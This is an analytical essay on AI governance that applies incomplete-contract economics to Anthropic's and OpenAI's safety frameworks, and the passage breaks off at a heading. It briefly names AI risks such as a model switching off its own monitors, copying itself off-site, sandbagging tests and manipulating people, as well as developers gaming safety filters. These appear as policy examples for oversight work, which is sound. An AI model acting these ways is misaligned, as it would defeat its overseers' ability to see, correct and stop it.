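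Hart illustrates it with a power plant that locates next to a coal mine. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities and nobody can say in advance which will matter. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the one that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract allows the mine to supply it. The mine can charge a high price for switching to coal with less ash, because fetching coal from elsewhere would be very expensive. A power company that fears this may build its plant at an equal distance from several mines and pay more for transport every year.

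If the plant buys the mine first, it can order the cleaner coal. Its managers need to foresee only that some decision about the coal will come up and that they will want to make it, not that the problem will be ash. This makes the approach attractive to anyone worried about unforeseen dangers, because the right to decide covers ash, sulphur and problems nobody has yet identified.

If the plant owns the mine, the mine's manager becomes an employee and needs permission to try a better way of running it. The new owner can withhold permission until it gets a share of the gain, so the manager has less reason to look for improvements. Whether the plant should own the mine depends on whose effort matters more, so the theory doesn't recommend giving every right to one party in all cases.

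The parties can also assign decision rights without transferring any property. Hart describes a contract that leaves out the quantity, quality and price of the coal. It specifies only that if the two sides bargain, the plant will make an offer and the mine can accept or reject it. The plant then offers slightly more than the cost of the clean coal, and the mine accepts because a small profit is better than none. This procedural rule protects the plant from a danger that neither side described. Hart has seen few such contracts, but the governance sections of safety frameworks look rather like them.

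Prisons are a closer parallel to AI, because most of the people who suffer from a bad decision are not parties to the contract. American governments sign elaborate contracts with private prison companies, covering food, hygiene, health care and education. Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 1997 that these contracts still leave large gaps on the use of force and the quality of the guards. A company can save money by hiring unqualified guards who don't know how to handle violence. A government that owns the prison can forbid this. The three economists judged the case for private prisons weak where preventing violence matters most, as in maximum-security prisons, and stronger for places such as halfway houses, where new ideas matter more.

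They added that competition can discipline private suppliers if customers react to poor quality, which may work fairly well for schools but hardly at all for prisons. In this respect, safety work at an AI developer is more like running a prison. Customers will notice if a model is slow or unreliable, but they are unlikely to notice whether the company gave its testers two weeks or two days, and many of the people a catastrophe would harm are not customers.

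### Control that shifts when something happens

Control can shift with events. Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton (1992) studied an entrepreneur who needs an investor's money. An entrepreneur in control may keep a failing company going because they enjoy running it. An investor in control may pursue profit by destroying what the entrepreneur values about the company, and the entrepreneur can't afford to pay the investor not to. Aghion and Bolton showed that it can be best for the entrepreneur to decide in good times and the investor in bad ones.

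Real investors use such terms. Hart reports that Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg (2003) studied contracts between venture capitalists and start-ups and often found control tied to measures that a court could check. An investor might take over the board if earnings or net worth fell below a set level, and give up most control rights if the company did very well. Control can move without anyone breaking a promise, and the contract doesn't have to describe what has gone wrong or what the investor should do about it.

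A safety framework could borrow the idea with a clause such as this invented one:

> If a model crosses any capability threshold, or an outside tester reports that it cannot rule this out, the decision to release the model passes from the chief executive to a panel that the company does not appoint.

It is hard to find a signal that should trigger a change of control. A start-up's earnings fall whether the cause is a new rival, a fraud or a fire, so they can reveal troubles that no one foresaw. AI safety has no measure that general. A threshold for biological weapons that refers to novices would leave the chief executive in charge while the AI agent in the drug company's laboratory produced its pathogen. Broader signals might do better, such as an incident that the developer can't explain within a month, or a large gap between the abilities it predicted and those it measured. But broad signals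 also produce false alarms, and a developer that fears losing control has a reason not to look for them. This is less of a problem in venture capital, where accountants track earnings anyway.

The new decision-maker also needs a useful way to exercise its power. Under an ordinary loan, control passes to the lender if the borrower misses a payment. In Hart's example, a manager owes 80 and the company will earn 100 next year, but the lender could get only 60 by seizing and selling the assets. The manager can refuse to pay and bargain the debt down to about 60, because the lender would get no more by seizing the assets. Similarly, a panel may approve many releases if its only alternative is to cancel the product and bankrupt the company.

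### The right to decide and the power to decide

Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A superior who knows little about the options will usually follow a well-informed subordinate's recommendation if the two want roughly the same things, because choosing blindly could be disastrous. The subordinate's information therefore gives them real authority.

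Suppose a board works out what to do in 20% of cases, while the company's managers know what they want to do in 90%. If the two learn independently, the board follows the managers' recommendation in 72% of cases, even though it holds every formal right. If the board investigated enough to work out what to do in half the cases, that share would fall to 45%. But Aghion and Tirole found that subordinates put less effort into finding things out when they expect their superiors to overrule them. A safety team that expects to lose every argument may stop looking for dangers that nobody has asked it about.

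Formal authority is also worth less if its holder can't replace the people under it. Buying the coal mine would do little for the power plant if only the old manager could run the mine, because the manager could demand an enormous pay rise for supplying the cleaner coal. AI companies depend heavily on people who can leave. OpenAI's board had the right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023, but within a week it agreed to take him back because most of the staff had threatened to leave.

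### Who decides at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's experts assess the risks of its models and draft a risk report. The company collects criticism from other staff and usually from trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans for development or release that depend on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision, the report and the internal criticism only after that.

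The Officer's role is unusually broad. The Officer interprets the policy, approves releases under it, reviews major contracts for consistency with it, receives reports of violations, and joins the chief executive in proposing changes. Under the policy, someone who disagrees with the Officer's reading of a threshold cannot appeal to a body whose job is to interpret the policy. The policy does guard against one obvious conflict by requiring that at least one board member receive any employee report about the Officer's own conduct.

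Under the policy, the Trust can demand an external review of a risk report, and the company needs the Trust's approval to choose the reviewers. But when the board votes on an amendment, the company only has to act "in consultation with" the Trust, so the Trust can object to the change but cannot stop it.

Anthropic also has a rule that shifts control in a modest way. The board and the Trust must approve a risk report that relies heavily on the risk from rivals' systems. This trigger depends on the company's own reasoning, unlike a fall in earnings. If the executives accept an analysis that finds the absolute risk to be low, they keep the decision, and they also judge whether that analysis is good enough.

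The executives only partly control what triggers the fuller external review. Either the board or the Trust can find that the public report leaves out important information, even if the executives disagree. But the company itself decides whether a model has met the other condition, crossing the automated-research threshold. Still, Anthropic has made some promises that bear on real authority. It will show unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, and it won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. These employees can't overrule anyone, but they can make it harder for the executives to be the only ones who know about the risks.

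OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the central decision to the chief executive or a designee, whom the board can overrule. Anthropic's board must approve an amendment, whereas an amendment at OpenAI stands unless the board reverses it, so inaction by the board blocks a change only at Anthropic. This difference may be small in practice if Anthropic's board follows its executives' recommendations as readily as Aghion and Tirole's model would suggest.

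### Why amending is easier than renegotiating

Hart and Moore found that a contract can be of little value when the two parties can later agree to rewrite it. A safety framework is even weaker, because one party can rewrite it alone.

Renegotiation removes a promise only when everyone who has a say prefers to drop it. Suppose a promised round of testing would delay a launch, costing the developer $200 million, and would spare the public an expected $1 billion of harm. If the public were a party to the promise and could bargain as one, the developer would have to offer at least $1 billion to get out of it. That is more than the delay would cost, so the testing would go ahead. If the delay cost $2 billion instead, the two could agree on a payment of, say, $1.5 billion, and both would be better off without the testing.

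A developer that can amend its own framework drops the testing in both cases and pays the public nothing. Its only reason to hesitate is that customers might leave, staff might resign, or legislators might lose patience. If it expects those losses to total less than $200 million, it abandons its promise even in the case where the promise was worth keeping. Publishing the changes, as Anthropic promises to do, makes a bad amendment riskier for the company because people hear about it. But this works only if readers understand what has changed, care about it, and have some way to make the company regret it.

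In the economists' models, renegotiation eventually leads to the right trade, and the only harm is that hold-up discourages investment beforehand. Letting a developer amend its safety commitments unilaterally can also discourage investment, but it can leave the public with a worse result afterwards too, because the developer can delete a promised review without replacing it.

Giving someone else a right of refusal would bring a framework closer to a contract. The holder would have to be well informed and gain nothing from an early launch. Anthropic could get part of the way by requiring the Trust's consent to amendments. That would replace only a few words of the policy, and it would probably do more to make the thresholds binding than redrafting them again. It would also slow good amendments, including those that close a newly discovered gap. A developer could limit the delay by letting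 executives tighten the rules at once and requiring consent only to loosen them, although people will sometimes disagree about whether a change tightens or loosens the rules.

### The last word outside the company

Ownership has always given a company only limited control. Under a definition by Hart that Tirole quotes, owners may use an asset in any way "not inconsistent with a prior contract, custom, or any law". Governments can therefore take back part of the power to decide, and the United States did so in June 2026.

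On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare recounted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The models returned on 1 July. An executive order issued the same month called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare fairly describes the result as a de facto licensing system, because a developer that has seen a rival lose two models for nearly three weeks will treat the next request as mandatory.

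The department's power did not come from Anthropic's policy, and amending the policy could not have removed it. The approval of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer was not enough to keep the models available, and neither the board nor the Trust could have changed that. Anyone who read only the policy to find out who decides would have missed the most powerful decision-maker.

The episode supports the theory on one point. An authority with the last word can act against a model even if the model has not crossed a threshold in the developer's text, so it can respond to a danger that the text leaves out. But the authority does not have to act, and an official who has not thought of a danger will leave the model alone, just as the developer would. Export controls also govern the movement of technology across borders and are not meant to protect everyone an AI model might harm.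 A department that administers them may care more about keeping a model from a foreign rival than about a risk to hospital patients at home. Hart's prison example assumes a government that acts on behalf of society, and the argument for public control weakens to the extent that the government doesn't.

An order to withdraw a model also comes late, after people have begun to use it. Access before release would help, but the government would still rely on the developer for much of its information, as a board relies on its managers. Anthropic asks its external reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a risk report, and they start from an assessment that the company's experts have already written. Officials who had the same 30 days and only the model to examine would have formal authority over its release, while most of the real authority would stay with the developer.

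## The case for fixed prohibitions and a cautious default

Another answer to unforeseen dangers is to leave less to decide, with a few absolute prohibitions and a safe default for everything else. The right to decide is worth less to someone who knows little, such as an official with 30 days to examine an unfamiliar model. A prohibition can require less knowledge. For example, a hospital can forbid its staff to reuse needles without knowing which infection the next patient carries, and a supervisor who knows far less than the nurses can enforce the rule because it leaves nothing to weigh up.

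Some of the economists who developed the theory of incomplete contracts later concluded that flexibility has drawbacks, even though it lets a text adapt to whatever happens. A flexible text gives people more to bargain over and more to resent than a rigid one does.

### Ruling out without ruling in

Hart and Moore (2004), in *Agreeing Now to Agree Later*, treat a contract as a list of possible outcomes. The parties promise never to consider anything off the list, but the contract doesn't guarantee any outcome on it, because they still have to bargain over what remains and either can refuse to trade. A tighter contract has a shorter list, and having no contract amounts to listing everything.

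In the opening example, a buyer needs a component that will be worth 20 if the buyer invests beforehand and nothing otherwise. It will cost the seller either 10 or 16 to make, with even odds. Both sides will see the cost, but a court can't verify it. When they bargain, they split the gain equally as far as the contract allows.

With no contract, the price is 15 if the cost is 10, and 18 if the cost is 16. The buyer gains 5 or 2, which averages 3.5. A loose contract that allows any price from 10 to 16 lowers the higher price to 16, and the buyer's average gain rises to 4.5. A tight contract fixes the price at 10. The seller then refuses to trade when the cost is 16, but the buyer gains 10 the other half of the time, for an average of 5.

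| Contract | Buyer's average gain, before investing | Joint average gain, before investing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 7 |
| Any price from 10 to 16 | 4.5 | 7 |
| Price fixed at 10 | 5 | 5 |

If the investment costs 4, the loose contract is best, because the buyer invests and every worthwhile trade happens. If it costs 4.8, the buyer won't invest under the loose contract. The two sides then need some rigidity, even though a fixed price of 10 will sometimes stop a trade that both would have liked. If they trade repeatedly, they can fix the price for 60% of the trades and leave it flexible for the rest, which gives the buyer just enough incentive to invest.

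The benefit of a rigid rule comes early, when someone relies on it. If a developer commits to never releasing a model without an outside test, a testing group has more reason to build tools for that developer's models. The drawback becomes obvious later, on the occasions when the developer has to hold back a useful model that everyone believes is safe.

Hart and Moore also consider which terms a contract should fix. In their example, an impresario hires a pianist a year ahead, before either knows whether Bach or Shostakovich will suit the occasion. They can often leave the music open because both gain from a good choice, but they need to settle the fee because any increase comes at the impresario's expense. Similarly, a safety framework can leave the choice of tests fairly open if the developer and the public both want tests that work. Their interests are more likely to clash over whether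 to launch before the tests are finished, so a fixed rule is better suited to that decision.

All of this assumes that the parties won't rewrite the contract, and Hart and Moore acknowledge that much of their earlier work assumed the opposite. They defend the change partly on psychological grounds. Suppose the pianist has agreed to play Bach for $15,000 and then asks for another $5,000 to play Shostakovich. The impresario may refuse even if the change is worth the money, because the request feels like extortion unless Shostakovich is plainly more work. Courts are also more willing to uphold a new bargain if circumstances have changed unexpectedly. A safety framework could adopt a similar test and let a developer loosen a rule only if it can point to a change in the facts. A missed sales target would not count. But an outsider, not the developer, would have to judge whether the facts had changed.

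### What people feel entitled to

In 2008 Hart and Moore proposed another drawback of flexibility, which arises even if nobody has to invest beforehand. In their theory, as described in *Contracts as Reference Points* (Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, 2011), people judge what they get against what their contract allowed. They don't feel entitled to anything the contract excludes, but they may feel entitled to the best result it permits. When they get less than that, they do only what the contract strictly requires, and do it grudgingly, which economists call shading.

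Fehr and colleagues tested this on students in Zurich, who traded for 15 rounds in groups of two buyers and two sellers, with new groups each round. A good was worth 140 to a buyer at normal quality and 100 at low quality. The seller's production cost was usually 20, but had a 20% chance of being 80. Low quality cost the seller 5 more than normal quality, so a seller who cared only about money would never have chosen it.

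Before anyone knew the cost, each buyer chose a rigid or a flexible contract, and the sellers competed for it in an auction that started at 35. The auction set the final price of a rigid contract but only the minimum price of a flexible one, which let the buyer later pay any amount from that minimum up to 140. Rigid prices were always too low to cover a cost of 80, so when the cost was that high, no trade took place and each side received 10. Standard theory predicted that buyers would always choose the flexible contract, since they could pay the same low price when the cost was low and still trade when it was high.

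| | Rigid contract | Flexible contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average price when the cost was low | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| Normal quality when the cost was low | 94% | 75% |
| Normal quality when the cost was high | No trade | 70% |
| Buyer's average profit | 77.9 | 68.9 |
| Seller's average profit | 18.1 | 27.2 |

Sellers earned more under flexible contracts but still sabotaged quality more often. Buyers seem to have noticed, because the share choosing the rigid contract rose from 38% in the first round to 56% in the last. But the two sides' combined profits were about 96 under either contract, because the trades that rigidity prevented cancelled out the benefit of better work. Rigidity helped buyers mostly at sellers' expense. If people had kept behaving the same way, buyers would have earned more with the flexible contract once costs were high nearly half the time.

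Two variations make the psychological explanation more convincing. In the first, the experimenters lowered the price ceiling in flexible contracts from 140 to 95, so a buyer facing a high-cost seller could pay only 95. These sellers received slightly less than before, yet the share delivering normal quality rose from 70% to 95%, presumably because they could no longer hope for a higher price. In the second, the experimenters replaced the auction with random draws from the earlier auction prices. Normal quality under rigid contracts fell from 94% to 84%, and rigid contracts were no longer clearly more profitable for buyers.

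The figure fell further, to 67%, in a companion experiment in Fehr, Hart and Zehnder's *Contracts, Reference Points, and Competition*, where buyers already knew the fixed price when they chose the rigid contract. Sellers apparently resented a low price more when the buyer had knowingly imposed it than when it came out of a competition they had taken part in.

Shading could occur inside an AI company. Suppose a framework allows a launch once safeguards are "adequate", and a product team is counting on a June launch. If the safety team asks for three more months, the engineers may answer its questions slowly or give it an outdated version of the model to test. A rule that bars any launch until an outside test is complete would give them less reason to feel cheated. But the experiments also suggest that people accept a rigid rule more readily if they think it was made fairly. Engineers may resent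 a rule that management wrote with their product in mind, so a developer would do better to settle its rules before anyone knows which launch they will delay.

### Why an extra clause can start an argument

The same psychology gives people a reason to leave out events they could easily describe. Few contracts in 2020 provided for a pandemic, for example, although a pandemic is not especially hard to define. *More Is Less* offers an explanation that Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart first circulated in 2013. Klein (2013), in *Hart on Incomplete Contracts*, considered it the most explicit of Hart's recent attempts to explain why contracts have gaps.

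Their model concerns a buyer who sometimes needs an extra part for a machine. Suppose there are three situations in which the part is worth buying:

| Situation | Cost to seller | Value to buyer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 14 |
| C | 40 | 50 |

If the contract covers only the machine, the two sides negotiate over the part when the need arises. In situation C, two fair-minded people would split the gain of 10 and agree on a price of 45.

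Suppose a court can tell that A or B has happened, but not which, and a clause in the contract sets a price of 10 for the part in either case. The clause doesn't apply in C, but both sides can argue from it. The seller starts from A, where it would make a profit of 4, which is the whole gain. The gain in C is larger by 6, so the seller adds half of that and asks for a profit of 7, or a price of 47. The buyer starts from B, where the seller would make no profit, and says the seller deserves only half of the extra 6, which gives a price of 43. They would have agreed on 45 without the clause, but now they are 4 apart, and no other price in the clause would bring them closer.

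A clause does less harm if it covers a single, precise situation, because the parties can then usually choose a price that divides the gain evenly without giving either side a better argument in other situations. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart think general terms can help too. Takeover agreements often let the buyer withdraw after a "material adverse change", and listing examples of such changes might only encourage arguments about events not on the list.

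Suppose a safety framework requires an outside review of any model that can design dangerous viruses, and a new model is good at designing toxins. A critic says the company should order a review because the danger is similar. The company replies that its drafters mentioned only viruses, so they can't have meant to include toxins. The company couldn't make that argument under a general rule against releasing a model while there is unanswered evidence that it could cause mass deaths.

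The theory supports leaving clauses out mainly when the two sides have similar ideas of what is fair. If they already disagree as much as they can, another clause can't increase the disagreement, and it prevents a dispute in the situation it covers. AI developers and their critics often disagree sharply about what is reasonable, and to that extent the theory supports writing down whatever they can.

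### Precaution when people know they may be missing something

People can't list possibilities that have never occurred to them, but they can remember earlier surprises. Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, argue that someone whose plans have repeatedly gone wrong for reasons they never considered has good grounds to expect it to happen again. Formal models of unawareness try to make this reasoning precise, and Grant and Quiggin use one to defend a version of the precautionary principle, a much-disputed idea from environmental policy.

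Here is a numerical version of their main example. A project will bring a benefit of 10 and has a 20% chance of causing damage. The planners think the damage would be 20, so they expect an average gain of 6. But one project in four has a hazard they have never thought of, which would raise the damage to 200. A study costing 1 would reveal it. Since the planners intend to go ahead whatever the study finds, it is a waste of money by their own figures, and they skip it. Projects like this lose 3 on average.

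The strong form of Grant and Quiggin's rule applies when there is a secure option, such as leaving things as they are. It excludes any plan that experience suggests may bring unpleasant surprises. The planners therefore reject the project and get 0, which is better than losing 3. But the strong rule also forbids the study, because planners who pay for it and discover the hazard end up 1 worse off than if they had done nothing. Grant and Quiggin call this "somewhat perverse". Their modified rule allows a risky plan if the planners can add a fallback that limits the loss. The planners can then do the study, go ahead with the project if it finds no hazard, and stop if it does, for an average gain of 3.5.

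The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that, because every option carries some risk, strong versions of the precautionary principle end up "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between" (quoted in Grant and Quiggin). Grant and Quiggin accept that their rule makes sense only if there is a secure option. It also requires a history of bad surprises. If most surprises in a field turn out to be mild or pleasant, the strong rule needlessly rejects good projects.

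In regulation, they interpret the principle as putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes the project. A regulator can't expect the proposer's own calculations to justify this burden, because when a calculation covers only known risks, extra caution never improves the result and usually makes it worse. Likewise, a developer whose risk assessment leaves out the real danger will see every delay as a waste. This is a reason to adopt the rule in advance and not reconsider it before each model release.

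### Prohibitions that need no forecast

None of these economists was writing about AI, but a safety framework could begin with a short list such as this invented one:

> No model may change or switch off the systems that monitor it, control the only means of shutting it down, or copy itself to a computer that the developer does not control.

The drafters can write these rules without a threat model, because whatever a model might do wrong, its developer will be better off being able to see and stop it. Staff can also usually check whether a model has permission to edit its own monitoring software without estimating how likely the model is to do so.

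But a list like this can't cover much. It wouldn't stop the AI agent in the drug company's laboratory from producing a pathogen, although working monitors might help someone notice. Many dangerous abilities are also useful, and banning all models that understand chemistry would prevent much good research.

People may also look for loopholes in any text. *Williamson Meets Hart* (Casas-Arce and Kittsteiner, 2008) describes a seller who can exploit the wording of a contract. Suppose a part is worth 100 to the buyer and costs 50 to make. The seller could spend 15 to invent an equally good version that costs only 20 to make. To encourage this, the contract fixes a price of 60 for either version, so the seller would earn 10 from the old part and 25 from inventing the new one.

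But suppose the seller can instead spend 5 to invent a useless part that costs 5 to make and fits the contract's description of the new version. A court can't tell it from a genuine improvement. The seller threatens to deliver the useless part, which would bring in 60 and leave a profit of 55. To avoid paying 60 for something useless, the buyer agrees to pay 105 for the old part, which gives the seller the same profit of 55. After the 5 spent on inventing the useless part, the seller ends up with 50, twice what a genuine improvement would have earned. The buyer loses 5, and the two sides together do worse than they would without a contract.

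Casas-Arce and Kittsteiner find that in an example like this, if the fake is cheaper to invent than the real improvement, no contract will get the seller to invent the real one, even if both sides foresee the trick. The two sides do best to leave the contract incomplete.

Their argument is strongest against rules that reward a developer for producing something. If a framework allows release once a filter blocks dangerous questions, the developer may build one that blocks the questions in the test and not much else. A flat prohibition offers no such reward, so the developer has less reason to fake anything. But it can still be badly worded. A ban on "releasing" a model might not cover a preview for ten thousand selected customers, so the drafters would do better to ban any use outside the company.

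### Holding back a model that nobody can explain

For everything the prohibitions don't cover, the framework needs a default. OpenAI's instruction to halt development at its Critical level is one example, but it applies only in the areas that its framework lists. A broader default might read:

> If a model shows a significant ability that the developer did not predict and cannot explain, the developer will not release the model or expand its internal use until an independent reviewer has accepted a written case that doing so is safe.

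This follows Grant and Quiggin's modified rule fairly closely and doesn't require anyone to know what harm the new ability might cause. The surprise triggers a study, the proposer carries the burden of proof, and the fallback is to leave the model where it is.

The developer could avoid the rule by claiming afterwards that it had expected the ability. To prevent this, the developer could record its predictions before testing begins. If it predicted that a model would solve between 20% and 35% of a set of laboratory-planning problems, and the model solves 60%, the rule applies. But the rule would not cover a model that performs as predicted and becomes dangerous because a customer connects it to new equipment.

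The written case might also be useless. Writing a persuasive document may be much cheaper than making a model safe, and if the reviewer can't tell whether the model is safe, the developer has a reason to spend its money on the document. A cautious default therefore depends on a reviewer who can examine the model and run new tests. Without such a reviewer, a longer ban may be safer than a requirement that persuasive writing alone can satisfy.

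A more common complaint would be needless delay. AI models often surprise their developers, and most surprises may turn out to be harmless, such as an unexpected ability to translate poetry. Stopping work for months after every surprise would be expensive, and patients might wait longer for a useful medical tool. The word "significant" in the clause should exclude the poetry example, though people will argue about borderline cases. The developer can also limit the disruption by having reviewers ready and by holding back only the new ability, if it can reliably switch that off. It should not promise that the hold will lapse after a set period, such as 30 days, because a deadline would put the burden back on the reviewer and reward the developer for responding slowly.

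The objection about less careful rivals is harder to answer, because a developer facing them may not have a secure option. Grant and Quiggin's planners can leave things as they are, but a developer can't do that by holding back its model if a rival is about to release a similar one.

How much this matters depends on how long the hold lasts. Suppose only the leading developer's model could cause a catastrophe, and the risk is 1% if a careful developer leads and 3% if a careless one does. If the careful developer has a 70% chance of leading, the overall risk is 1.6%. A year's pause might halve the careful developer's risk but reduce its chance of leading to 50%, which would raise the overall risk to 1.75%. A three-week hold that also halved the careful developer's risk, but reduced its chance of leading only to 68%, would lower the overall risk to 1.3%.

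These figures are invented, and a developer could easily choose others that suit it. But they suggest that the objection applies much more to long pauses than to short holds. It is a weak objection to the prohibitions, because keeping a model from switching off its own monitors hardly slows its developer. If rivals adopted the same default, each would also lose less of its lead during a hold, although someone would have to check that they all complied.

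## The case for a stated purpose and a text that changes

A hold gives a developer time to study a surprise, but the developer may then find that the framework itself is out of date. Suppose a reviewer finds that a model's unexpected skill at planning laboratory work comes from outside software, but every test in the framework examines the model on its own. The developer then needs tests that include the software, which applying the old rules more strictly won't provide.

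Anthropic and OpenAI both call their frameworks living documents. On this view, a developer should bind itself to an aim and treat its thresholds, tests and safeguards as the best means it currently knows. An invented clause in this spirit might read:

> The developer will keep the risk of catastrophe from its models as low as it reasonably can. It will review the rules below every six months and replace any rule that no longer serves this aim.

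Even though no rule mentions laboratories, this clause obliges the developer to act once someone on its staff realises that an AI agent in a drug company's laboratory could produce a pathogen. Until then the clause adds little, so its effect depends heavily on how hard the developer looks for new dangers. It also depends heavily on who decides what is reasonable.

### Why Anthropic took figures out of its policy

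Anthropic's first policy set some exact figures for testing, including a sixfold safety buffer between a model that had passed its tests and one that would be dangerous. The company measured the buffer in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. Suppose a model with 1 unit of effective compute only just passes. If the next full test comes at 4 units and the danger begins no earlier than 6, the developer will find out about the danger in time.

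That reasoning works only if someone knows how quickly a model's abilities grow. If the abilities jump at 3 units, the model becomes dangerous before the next test, even though the developer has followed the rule exactly. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. It now informally estimates how further scaling and research will affect a model's results. It also dropped a rule about using 1% of compute to draw out a model's abilities, and promised instead to match the effort it would expect from an adversary.

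Anthropic gave similar reasons for no longer fixing its tests in advance. Its most accurate tests changed so often that it was impractical for the board to approve them beforehand. An old test could miss new risks, and it could also signal danger when a model was still well below the real threshold. In the same revision, Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because its teams had been running frequent tests instead of better ones.

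These reasons are sensible and come from experience of using the rules. But an outsider with access to the records could have checked whether the company kept to a sixfold buffer, and would find it much harder to show that an informal estimate is too optimistic.

In March 2025 Anthropic also withdrew a promise to define the tests for each level of safeguards by the time it had models at the level below. It had found that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. A developer that keeps this promise has a regular chance to look for what is missing from the list, but only after a model has approached a danger already on it.

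### From firm promises to public goals

The February 2026 rewrite went further. Anthropic describes its policy as an attempt to deal with risks "not present at the time the policy is written". When it wrote the first version in 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces. They can now browse the web, run code and operate computers, and each new ability has brought new risks. Anthropic had specified the safeguards for the next levels of ability in detail and left those for later levels largely undefined, hoping to add them as it learned more.

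Anthropic offered evidence in favour of fixed rules while explaining why it now has fewer of them. It says its firm requirements did some good. It could not launch certain models without a package of safeguards called ASL-3, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, so its staff developed better filters to block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic activated the package in May 2025 at a cost it considered reasonable.

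The thresholds worked less well. Once Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long trial in a real laboratory, which the company supported, also gave ambiguous results. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before the studies finish. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, but it could hardly persuade governments or rivals to act on a danger it could not establish.

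Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research institute, which judged that RAND's strictest security standard was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have written the higher levels of its policy, which it had left blank, so that they were easy to meet, but it says this would have defeated the spirit of the policy. Instead, it admitted that it could not promise to meet them alone.

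According to GovAI, the old text also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. GovAI argues that a company that could not meet its own requirements under the old policy could either pause and fall behind or invoke an escape clause about less careful rivals. Invoking the clause would give it a reason to play down the risk it was adding. GovAI would rather the company drop the promise and explain why.

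That argument supports honesty about what a developer can do, but it doesn't show that a developer must replace an unrealistic promise with a goal. GovAI itself suggests firm promises that Anthropic could realistically have made, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain level of ability. A company can keep promises like these whatever its rivals do and whatever new danger appears.

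Anthropic introduced two documents to make up for the lost promises. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals, often with target dates, and the company reports publicly on whether it has met them. It hopes the prospect of failing in public will push its staff as launch requirements used to. In its Risk Reports, the company has to explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks and record any noteworthy departure from the safeguards described in the previous report.

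### Searching beyond the list

OpenAI (2023) made the search for "unknown-unknowns" one of the five elements of its first Preparedness Framework. The framework covered four categories of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting autonomously. OpenAI described this list as "almost certainly not exhaustive".

OpenAI gave the search to its Preparedness team, which also ran the tests. If the team found a new kind of risk, it would draft a change to the framework and summarise the evidence for and against. The proposal would go through much the same internal approval as an amendment does today. The team reported every month and could ask for a faster decision if a severe risk developed suddenly.

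This procedure made particular people responsible for looking for new dangers and gave them a way to get the text changed. It gave them less guidance on how to look, beyond following new research and watching for misuse. The framework's automatic limits on release and development applied only to the tracked categories. A model with a newly discovered danger could therefore stay in use while executives discussed whether to add a category, unless they chose to act sooner.

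OpenAI removed this element in April 2025. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the new text, welcomed the removal, arguing that the element had never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it. If so, the removal changed little in practice. A duty to search is easy to neglect, because until something goes wrong nobody can name the danger a better search would have found.

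In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company presented the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. A risk now has to meet five criteria before OpenAI will track it:

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify how the ability would lead to severe harm |
| Measurable | Tests can follow the ability closely |
| Severe | The harm would reach the framework's minimum scale |
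| Net new | People could not cause the same harm with the tools of about 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | The harm is immediate, or nobody can feasibly put it right |

The criteria keep the list short and give the company's testers something definite to do. But a danger can meet the first two only after somebody has explained it and worked out how to measure it. The last criterion excludes harm that builds up slowly and could still be repaired, even if society is unlikely to notice it in time.

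OpenAI created Research Categories for dangers that don't yet qualify. The original five were long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI promised to develop threat models and tests for each, and to review the research periodically. The 2023 framework had no such category for dangers that were only partly understood. But all five are named dangers, so the new categories lengthen the list without requiring anyone to look for dangers that aren't on it.

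Persuasion shows how much a framework's list of dangers can depend on its criteria for inclusion. Between April 2025 and May 2026, the danger changed much less than companies' frameworks did. OpenAI dropped persuasion in the April 2025 revision of its framework. Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its own, drawing on its earlier research into how AI systems manipulate people. It also expanded its treatment of models that might interfere with attempts to direct, modify or shut them down. In May 2026, OpenAI included manipulation in the separate framework it wrote for regulators. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

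Anthropic handles gaps in its list differently, by requiring each Risk Report to give the company's criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the chapter on misaligned models defends several numbered claims, including that the threat modelling is sufficient. A critic who thinks of a missing route to disaster can therefore show that the company has made a mistake, whereas under a bare list the company would still have kept to its text. But this claim concerns only misaligned models, and the report could still omit a quite different kind of danger.

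*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Lily Stelling and colleagues, 2025), an outside assessment, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Among other gaps, nearly all the companies failed to look systematically for unknown risks.

### What the law requires

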